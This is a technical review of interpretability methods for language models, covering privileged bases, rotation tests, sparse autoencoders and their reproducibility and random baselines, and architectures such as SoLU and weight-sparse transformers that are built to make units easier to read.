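The two groups agree on most of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they changed about 70% of answers with a direction in the residual stream and 4% with one in the MLP activations. Their criticism of the second experiment is convincing, but the fall in preference still matters, since several components that each shift it by half could together change the answer. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by testing directions on new inputs and checking that swapping the whole layer has a similar effect. Removing the ignored part can give a useful warning, but the copying network shows that this test can't be decisive.

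### Labels and hypotheses come first

These methods can find only what the researcher has thought to look for, and her examples determine what a label means. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe meant to detect politicians. It may instead detect political content in general if her examples are all names of people, some of them politicians, or people in general if she compares politicians' names with random words.

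DAS needs a hypothesis about an algorithm as well as labels. In the benchmark, every method did badly on the carry variable in two-digit addition, with scores of 29 to 33 in Gemma 2 2B, which Mueller and colleagues regard as chance. They suggest that the models may not have this variable or may represent it nonlinearly. The low scores are consistent with either explanation.

A perfect score can also come with the wrong description. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". They proposed that the model represents whether the first word implies the second. Swapping 256 rotated dimensions in layer 9 gave the predicted answer every time. But a second rotation split these dimensions into one part for each word's identity, and swapping one of those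 parts alone gave the predicted answer 98% of the time. Geiger and colleagues found that the dimensions represented the two words rather than the relation between them only because they tested that alternative.

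## Dictionary learning where no basis is privileged

A researcher without labels or a hypothesis can still search for directions using only recorded activation vectors. This can work even in the residual stream, where the architecture doesn't favor any particular axes, because the statistics of the activations can distinguish some axes from others.

### How data can supply the axes

Suppose a layer with two coordinates represents two features along perpendicular directions that a researcher doesn't know. Each feature is present on one input in ten, independently of the other, and when present is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The researcher tries different pairs of perpendicular axes. For each pair, she adds the absolute values of an input's coordinates along the two axes and averages the sum over many inputs.

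| Features present | Share of inputs | Sum on the true axes | Sum on axes 45 degrees off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 18% | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both | 1% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.27 |

When one feature is present, the rotation splits its value of 1 into two coordinates of size 0.71. In the rare case that both are present, the activation vector lies along one of the rotated axes, so the sum of the coordinates' sizes is smaller after the rotation. On axes only 10 degrees off, the average sum is 0.23. Minimizing this average therefore finds the true axes, though not their order or sign.

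The search relies on the features being rare. If each were present on more than about 59% of inputs, axes rotated by 45 degrees would have a lower average than the true ones.

The method also relies on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the two features instead take Gaussian values with the same variance as before, 0.1. Rotating two independent Gaussian variables of equal variance gives two more with the same distribution, so the average is 0.50 for every pair of axes. The researcher could not tell which pair the network uses, however much data they had.

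Independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method, uses this difference. It looks for a linear change of axes that makes the coordinates as independent as possible, often by making them as non-Gaussian as possible. Its standard uniqueness theorem is that if the activations are an invertible linear mixture of independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian, then any linear map that makes the coordinates independent recovers the sources, except for their order, sign and scale.

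A ReLU layer leaves almost the same freedom, since its neurons can be reordered and rescaled by positive factors. Non-Gaussian data can therefore determine the axes of a linear layer nearly as tightly as a nonlinearity would. But the theorem requires independent sources and no more of them than dimensions, and features in a language model probably meet neither condition.

### More directions than dimensions

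When a layer has more features than dimensions, as in the pentagon with five features in two dimensions, ICA can return at most one axis per dimension. Dictionary learning instead looks for more directions than dimensions, chosen so that each activation vector is close to a weighted sum of a few of them.

When there are more feature directions than dimensions, the same vector can be explained by many combinations of features. In the pentagon, for example, a vector of length 1 along one feature's direction also equals 1.62 times the sum of the two neighbouring directions. The first explanation uses one feature with a total strength of 1, and the second uses two with a total strength of 3.24, so preferring small totals selects the first. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) explains that recovering many feature values from fewer coordinates is possible only because most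 of the values are zero. Recovering them exactly is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use approximations.

The most common approximation is the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which is usually much wider than the layer under study. Given an activation vector x, its encoder computes the hidden values

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

and its decoder uses them to rebuild x:

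x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Researchers call each hidden unit a feature, although it remains to be shown that the network represents anything corresponding to it. The column dᵢ of W_d is the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise halve fᵢ and double dᵢ, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Another option is to fix every direction's length at 1.

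The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate active features. Suppose x is 10 times a direction of length 1, and only that feature is active. The loss is (10 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 10 − λ/2 rather than at f = 10. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer designs limit the number of active features instead of penalizing their values. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest hidden values for each input, and BatchTopK autoencoders apply the limit across a batch of inputs.

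Dictionary learning does not require a privileged basis in the layer under study. If the stream is rotated by O, replacing Wₑ with WₑO⁻¹, W_d with OW_d and b_d with Ob_d gives the same hidden values and the same loss. Every dictionary for network A therefore has an equally good counterpart for its rotated copy, B. Training may still depend slightly on the stored axes, because researchers usually train autoencoders with Adam, which scales each parameter's update separately.

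### What early sparse autoencoders found

#### Small language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied dictionary learning mainly to the residual streams of two small Pythia models. They evaluated automatic descriptions of 150 features from each of several methods, using the correlation score that OpenAI had introduced for GPT-2 XL's neurons.

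On average, the autoencoder's features scored higher than the stored coordinates, random directions, principal components and ICA components. Individual scores varied widely, with the first five features in one dictionary ranging from −0.11, for a feature described as "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for one described mainly as the number 5. The autoencoder's advantage shrank with depth. ICA scored about as high by layer 4 of the smaller model, and the autoencoder barely beat the alternatives in the final layer. This may reflect the scoring method, because later features may be easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

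The stored coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions. De Varda and colleagues later found a small advantage for stored coordinates, but a comparison of 150 units could easily miss an effect of that size.

Among the alternatives, ICA did best. Cunningham and colleagues explain this by arguing that interference from many other features should look roughly Gaussian along a typical direction, so a direction that carries a real feature should have heavier tails. But interpretability scores had a correlation of only about 0.2 with kurtosis or skew, so heavy tails are a weak guide to whether a direction is interpretable.

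The dictionaries also lost information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token) rose from 25 to 40.

#### A layer that has a privileged basis

Cunningham and colleagues had mixed results with MLP layers, where many features never activated. Bricken and colleagues had more success with the activations of a 512-neuron MLP layer in a one-layer transformer. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and periodically reset features that had stopped activating.

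The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has a ReLU and therefore a privileged basis, but one of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. With dictionary learning, they found features that had specific causal effects and did not correspond to any single neuron. Dictionary learning can therefore be useful even when a layer has a privileged basis.

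They had also tried to prevent the problem by training models with very sparse activations, some with only one active neuron at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together. Each feature calls for a different next token.

- If the neuron is on only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82.
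- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. Its average loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

Training favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues argue that this comes from the loss that language models minimise, and that an autoencoder avoids the problem because it minimises squared error.

#### Claude 3 Sonnet

For its May 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

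The features include one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which also responds to images of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others respond to brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Changing the features' values changed the model's behaviour in ways that matched their descriptions. This is better evidence than the descriptions alone, since changing a feature that had no role in the model's computation would not affect its behaviour.

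The share of features that were inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens rose with dictionary size, from about 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which had about 12 million live features. The study reports that its set of features is incomplete and that it has no rigorous way to check whether the features capture the model's computations.

### The autoencoder's own privileged basis

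Someone who thinks that interpreting single units requires a privileged basis could argue that the autoencoder supports their view, because its hidden layer applies a ReLU to each entry separately and so has a privileged basis. Bricken and colleagues point out how similar a sparse autoencoder is to a language model's MLP layer. When the researcher interprets the autoencoder's French feature, she is interpreting a single neuron in the autoencoder, not in the language model.

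Unlike the residual stream, the autoencoder's hidden layer has a privileged basis, and the sparsity penalty strengthens this effect. Rotating the hidden values and the decoder together would leave the reconstruction unchanged, but it would usually raise the sum of the hidden values' absolute values, and so raise the loss. Rotating a sparse probe's weights usually raises the sum of their absolute values in the same way.

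The other unsupervised methods are similar. The sum of absolute values in the two-feature example treats each candidate axis separately, as do the measures of non-Gaussianity in ICA. Clustering assigns each vector to one cluster. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* reports that, in one layer of an image classifier, clustering gave more interpretable directions than a sparse autoencoder, so finding such directions doesn't require an explicit hidden layer.

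But this objection doesn't show that the layer under study needs a privileged basis. The autoencoder's nonlinearity makes the method look for directions along which activity is sparse, but where those directions lie in the stream depends on the activations. With the Gaussian features, no axes satisfy this criterion better than any others. Linear probes are a further counterexample, because they have no hidden layer.

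The objection identifies a real risk. The autoencoder has special axes of its own, so a clear pattern on one of its units might come from the autoencoder rather than the language model. Researchers have investigated this by retraining autoencoders, comparing them with simpler tools, and replacing parts of them with random numbers.

### Do different runs find the same features?

If a dictionary lists the network's own features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. The order of an autoencoder's features is arbitrary, so they paired the features of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize the overall similarity of the paired directions. They did this separately for encoder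 and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

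Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a universal list of the model's features. Runs might instead differ because the network has a fixed list of features, far too many for any dictionary to hold, and each run finds a different subset. Many unshared features did have good descriptions, which fits this explanation. But larger dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones, whereas larger samples from a fixed list should overlap more.

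The amount of disagreement depends on the method. ReLU autoencoders with the penalty described above agreed more than TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies found that over 90% of features recurred in small dictionaries of this type. Longer training also increased the overlap. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says the overlap is often less than half and recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

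#### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more optimistic results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream and estimated how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none, and the first group was larger.

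The reconstruction and the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable features. Removing unstable features barely affected either, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate for their lower activity. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns. Descriptions of 39% of them mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features.

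The unstable features differed between runs, but together they occupied a similar subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run learns a different basis for the same region of activation space. If so, that region has the same problem as the residual stream, because neither the architecture nor the statistics of the data pick out one set of axes. Researchers could still study the region as a whole, but a label on any one direction would apply only to the training run that learned it.

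The evidence for a shared region is weaker than the evidence for the stable features because the region is large. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of any direction. But a classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run did about as well on another run, which a random subspace wouldn't explain.

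#### Would more data help?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's after 5 million tokens, so a researcher who judged the dictionaries only by reconstruction would miss most of the difference between them.

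Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such autoencoders will eventually agree, under two strong conditions. Training must approach the best possible solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features, though possibly in a different order. The second condition plays the role that the uniqueness theorem plays in ICA, but they assume it rather than prove it, and nobody knows whether it holds for a language model's activations.

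As Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty λ, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly. If the activations had one correct sparse decomposition, one might expect a kink in the trade-off where the dictionary reached it. They note that the lack of a kink is only some evidence against a unique decomposition.

Even when a unique answer exists, training may not find it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to identify the features. Three other designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance.

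When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real features, so these percentages may not carry over to language models. But they show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the directions that produced them.

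### Do dictionary features help probes?

If dictionary features match the properties a model represents, a probe trained on them should need fewer examples than one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

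For each task, they selected the autoencoder features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those features. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations. They chose a method for each task using validation data, then measured its performance on new examples. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes to the options made the average result slightly worse.

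Autoencoder probes also gave no consistent advantage when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

This is good evidence against using current dictionaries as a general starting point for probes, but weaker evidence that their features don't belong to the network. A researcher's label may cover several of the network's features or only part of one, and a probe can combine all the coordinates in whatever way fits the label. The comparison also gives every method labels, and dictionaries are least useful when labels are available, because their main purpose is to suggest properties that nobody has labelled. However, when Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoder features to find mislabelled data and misleading patterns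 in data sets, simpler methods gave similar results.

### Comparing dictionaries with random baselines

Descriptions of dictionary features can score well even when the language model is untrained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random networks had description scores similar to those from the trained ones.

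A feature from a random network may still describe the network's activations correctly. The network turns each token into its own vector and passes it on, so a feature can respond to one word. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers mostly preserve. When they gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

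One difference was that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract properties, while features from random networks remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. A good description therefore shows that a feature tracks something in the text, but not that the model learned to compute it.

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In their first baseline, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values during training. In the second, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. In the third, the encoder directions were random and fixed. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B.

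| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of a probe on one feature | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would give the probe an accuracy of 0.50. The editing score measures whether swapping feature values can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. Features had similar description scores when the decoder stayed near its random start (0.88) and when it trained freely (0.90).

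Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given direction lying within reach of one of the 73,728 random starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that standard tests can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. One reason is that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of random directions, some will track almost any property by luck.

The baselines are only partly random, though. The encoder trains freely in two of them, so it could learn to respond to real features even when the decoder directions are arbitrary. The decoder can also learn within its limit. A direction that starts perpendicular to the French direction can turn until the cosine between them is 0.6, far above anything chance would produce in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the encoder instead learns to pick useful combinations from many random directions, but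 they haven't confirmed this.

No single baseline matched the fully trained autoencoder on every test. Keeping the decoder near its random start preserved editing performance but lowered the probe's accuracy, while freezing it preserved the probe's accuracy but made editing worse. Across two language models and three seeds, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, gave better probes in 21 and edited better in 20. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. A score of 0.90 for a dictionary's descriptions means little when a largely random dictionary scores 0.88. The consistent gap in variance explained, however, is evidence that training finds structure in the activations.

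## What role the argument should keep in interpretability methods

A researcher who wants to know what a layer represents can inspect its individual coordinates, train a probe or fit a dictionary. The argument about privileged bases could guide her choice by ruling out some units, telling her what to expect before she runs a test, or giving her a reason to start with units she doesn't have to fit. Engineers could also use it as a reason to build networks whose units are easier to interpret. These uses are compatible, but they have different drawbacks.

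### Ruling out units in advance

On the strictest view, researchers should ask what a single unit means only where the architecture gives the layer a privileged basis. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues point out that the computation in such a layer is also easier to follow if its features line up with its neurons. For example, if one ReLU neuron represents only French and has a bias of −2, it outputs zero for French signals weaker than 2. If the network instead spreads French over 50 neurons that also represent other features, no description that simple is available.

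Anyone who knows the architecture can apply the rule without running the model. Following it would also have kept earlier circuit studies from treating MLP outputs as neurons, a mistake that Arora and colleagues pointed out.

The main problem with requiring a privileged basis is that the rule rejects units before anyone has looked at them. de Varda and colleagues found that the stored residual-stream axes of 12 language models do slightly better than random ones, and some transformers trained under unusual constraints have stream coordinates that are easy to read. Passing the rule is also weak evidence that a unit is interpretable, since every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL passes it and most of them were hard to describe.

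### Setting an expectation and testing it

A weaker version of the argument treats the architecture as a reason to expect a result, which a rotation test can then overturn. De Varda and colleagues argue that the choice of tools depends on the test's result. If the axes are arbitrary, only methods that work with directions or subspaces make sense. If the axes are special, studying single units is justified, and methods that ignore the axes miss something. Their result fell in between, so they see a use for both kinds of methods.

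Suppose a layer has 1,000 coordinates, and a coordinate passes if it tracks one of 50 labelled properties well enough on new text. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The researcher finds that 60 coordinates pass. She then rotates the recorded activation vectors at random 20 times and scores the new coordinates in the same way each time. On average 55 pass, with a standard deviation of 6 between rotations. The layer's own axes are therefore

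(60 − 55)/6 = 0.83

standard deviations above the average. If the axes were arbitrary, their count would be one more draw from the same distribution, and about one draw in five would be at least this high. The 60 passes are no evidence that the layer's coordinates are special, although "we found 60 interpretable units" would sound like a discovery.

If 180 coordinates had passed, the count for the layer's own axes would be (180 − 55)/6, or about 21, standard deviations above the average, which would be strong evidence that the axes matter.

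The test is less informative about which coordinates matter. Suppose some coordinates are special and always pass, while the rest pass as often as random directions do, which is 5.5% of the time. For 180 to pass, about 132 coordinates must be special, and about 48 of the other 868 must pass anyway. Roughly a quarter of the coordinates that pass would then be no better than random directions, and the test doesn't identify which ones.

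A researcher interested in one coordinate needs a different comparison, because she probably chose it for its high score. Suppose she measures how strongly each of the 1,000 coordinates correlates with French on 600 texts. Even if none is related to French, the best one will typically reach a correlation of about 0.14 by chance. She should therefore compare her coordinate with the best of 1,000 rotated ones, or measure its correlation again on new texts.

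If 60 coordinates pass the test on the stored axes and 55 pass on random axes, the stored axes aren't necessarily arbitrary, because the difference of five could be real. De Varda and colleagues could detect a small advantage partly because it appeared in nearly every model they tested. A researcher could also search for the best rotation, as they did, to measure the gain from giving up the stored axes. If 600 rotated coordinates passed in the hypothetical layer after such a search, the stored axes would be a poor choice even though they beat random ones.

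The main drawback of this approach is that, with 20 rotations, the researcher has to score 21,000 coordinates instead of 1,000. This takes a lot of compute if a language model writes a description of each. She could score a random sample from each set of axes, but the spread would be larger. The answer also depends on which score she uses, as it did for image networks.

### Preferring units that nobody had to fit

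Arora and colleagues give a more practical reason to begin with neurons. Nobody knows what properties the true features have, so a dictionary's assumptions about them may be wrong, and until researchers know more, "it seems prudent to exhaust the neuron basis first". They list several problems with learned units:

- A dictionary rebuilds the activations imperfectly, so a circuit made of its features needs an extra error term that nobody can interpret.
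- A general feature may split into several narrower ones, or stay inactive in cases that a more specific feature covers.
- Anyone who wants to follow a model through training has to pay the cost of fitting dictionaries along the way, whereas the neurons come with the model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski provide evidence that fitted units can reflect the choices of the person who fits them. They compared trained transcoder features with their random values before training. In transcoders that keep a fixed number of active features, the reading directions of features that matched a neuron ended up roughly perpendicular to where they started. The other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, so many of them had moved fairly little.

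They then trained transcoders whose reading directions started at those of the neurons, with some noise added. The share of features with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron's reading direction rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Two dictionaries can therefore fit a layer about equally well even if only one consists mostly of approximate neurons. The starting values seem to determine which one a researcher gets, and she can't use the loss to judge which is closer to the truth. This problem may be less severe in other designs, since most active features in a JumpReLU transcoder turned far from their starting directions.

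However, fixing a unit in advance is not enough to make it a good one. A researcher could also choose a random rotation before seeing any data and use its axes without any fitting. The privileged basis is the reason to choose neurons over those axes, so the preference for fixed units is much weaker in the residual stream, where the stored coordinates are barely better than random ones.

The main drawback is that the fixed units may be the wrong ones. Dictionaries can contain features for specific word pairs and other rare properties that have no dedicated neuron. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them.

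Researchers who use neurons still have choices to make. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 of the most active neurons for each token and treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Both settings can affect how readable the neurons look, so researchers should decide on them before comparing neurons with anything else.

Their advice to people who develop dictionaries is that a new dictionary should have to outperform a well-prepared set of neurons. Even critics of the preference for neurons could accept it in this role. Arora and colleagues ask for the same comparison and point out that an influential study of transcoder circuits didn't include it. The study compared transcoders with neurons above an activation threshold, but never traced circuits through the neurons with the full method.

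### Designing networks with readable units

The remaining proposal is to change the network. Elhage and colleagues argue in *Softmax Linear Units* that interpretability researchers are unusual in trying to reverse engineer networks that people in their own field design. If two architectures perform equally well, the field could choose the one that is easier to understand.

#### Softmax linear units

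The activation function in their 2022 experiment is SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by that input's softmax share:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each activation by its share. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which has length 3.8, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. It therefore shrinks a feature spread over several neurons much more than a feature on one neuron. This adds to the pressure that an ordinary activation function already creates for features to align with neurons.

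SoLU alone made neurons easier to interpret, but it reduced performance as much as making the model 30% to 50% smaller would. Adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU restored performance in models with up to about 50 billion parameters.

Some of the researchers measured interpretability by looking at the passages that activated a neuron most, without knowing which model it came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and judged whether a single idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They did this for 60 neurons from each ordinary model and 60 from each SoLU model, at five sizes. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models, although both kinds have privileged MLP neurons.

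In the 64-layer model, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without it. Each group had 60 neurons, so the difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

The extra LayerNorm causes a more serious problem because it can enlarge a vector that SoLU has just shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this lets features spread over many neurons pass through the layer as small activations. One of them checked about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to these words. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the theory. A researcher who studied only the values before the LayerNorm could wrongly think that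 she had found all the features.

The researchers later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability. A neuron's strongest activations show only what it does when it is very active, and the researchers no longer think this is a good guide for designing architectures. SoLU therefore shows that an architecture can change how readable a neuron's strongest activations are with little loss in performance, but not that the neurons have only one meaning.

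#### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained the weights instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models. They also required about three quarters of the activations at each type of unit to be zero.

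Limiting the number of nonzero weights during training makes the axes special even in the residual stream of a network whose architecture is close to GPT-2's. If the stream were randomly rotated, a neuron that had read one coordinate would need a nonzero weight for every coordinate, as a sparse probe would, so the rotated network would break the limit. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few stream coordinates, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many of them.

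To see whether this made the networks easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it with every other unit fixed at its average value. The units were neurons, attention channels, and reads and writes of single stream coordinates. On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with a similar loss on its training data. Deleting a circuit's units from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

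In one of the tasks, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. An early MLP layer computes two values for each token. One is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value to the end of the string. Its sign determines which mark the model predicts.

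A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and writes the result to one coordinate of the stream, where a larger value represents deeper nesting. This average shrinks as the text gets longer. If two brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.2 over 10 tokens and 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers used the explanation to predict a previously unknown failure in the whole network. A rule that admitted only units privileged by the architecture would have excluded the nesting coordinate.

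The main drawback of these models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect them never to reach the level of the most advanced models, and had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

Readability was also incomplete, since only some units had one meaning across all the training text. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also did other things. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so the researchers think someone could have found it without a task in mind. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and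 the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea from units to weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models, including a small Pythia model. Counting only nonzero weights matters because a zero weight does nothing and could therefore be treated as already explained. If 999 of every 1,000 weights were zero, including them would make nearly every weight count as explained before anyone had interpreted the network.

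A sparse model could also help explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they edited the sparse model's quotation-mark coordinate and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. But the bridges are learned, and each is essentially a sparse autoencoder whose hidden layer is the sparse model's residual stream, so this approach brings back the problems of fitted units.

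#### Breaking the symmetry inside attention heads

In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) removed the freedom to rotate the vectors inside an attention head by adding a vector to every query and another to every value. These added vectors are random rather than learned. They change with each batch of training data but have fixed averages, which the network uses after training.

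The average query vector is 0.5 in each of the head's 64 coordinates, so it points along the diagonal rather than along any one axis. This gives the head a preferred direction but leaves it free to rotate around that direction. The random variation removes this remaining freedom because it is larger in some coordinates than in others.

A token whose key points in the preferred direction gets a higher attention score from every query. Adding 1 to its score multiplies its attention weight by about 2.7, before the head rescales the weights to add up to 1. A researcher can therefore find out which tokens a head favours in general just by comparing their keys with this one known direction.

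Silverstein and colleagues checked whether the networks used this direction by comparing it with the keys of all 50,304 vocabulary tokens. If the keys pointed in random directions, the most aligned one would have a cosine similarity of about 0.58. The most aligned tokens had an average similarity of 0.73 in the modified models and 0.49 in ordinary ones. In one head, the most aligned tokens were words that often begin a sentence, such as "Considering", "Given" and "Overall", while the least aligned were fragments such as "oll" and "arn". Sentence openers were consistently among the most aligned tokens across 12 modified models.

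These comparisons come from 124-million-parameter models trained with an unusual optimiser, energy conserving descent, and the change was meant to improve training loss under that optimiser. Under AdamW, the standard optimiser, the change raised the best loss from 3.38 to 3.53. Silverstein and colleagues say the average gain on a set of logic puzzles, 4.8 percentage points with a standard deviation of 8.8, is not significant. The samples were small. The method also provides only one readable direction per head, not a full set of readable axes.

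### Matching the control to the claim

Whether the axes matter depends on what a researcher claims. The rotation test is essential if she claims that coordinate 7 represents French, but irrelevant if she claims only that French is linearly readable from a layer.

| Claim | Does it depend on the axes? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| This unit means X | Yes | Score randomly rotated coordinates in the same way, then check the label on ordinary text |
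| X is linearly readable | No, if the probe can use every coordinate and any penalty on its weights ignores rotations | Test the probe on new texts, and train one on an untrained copy of the network |
| X causes Y | No, if the edit is along a direction or subspace, because a rotated network has an equivalent edit | Make edits of the same size along random directions, and repeat the edit on new inputs |
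| Two networks represent things alike | Depends on the measure | For measures based on distances, compare untrained networks; for matched units, rotate one of the networks |

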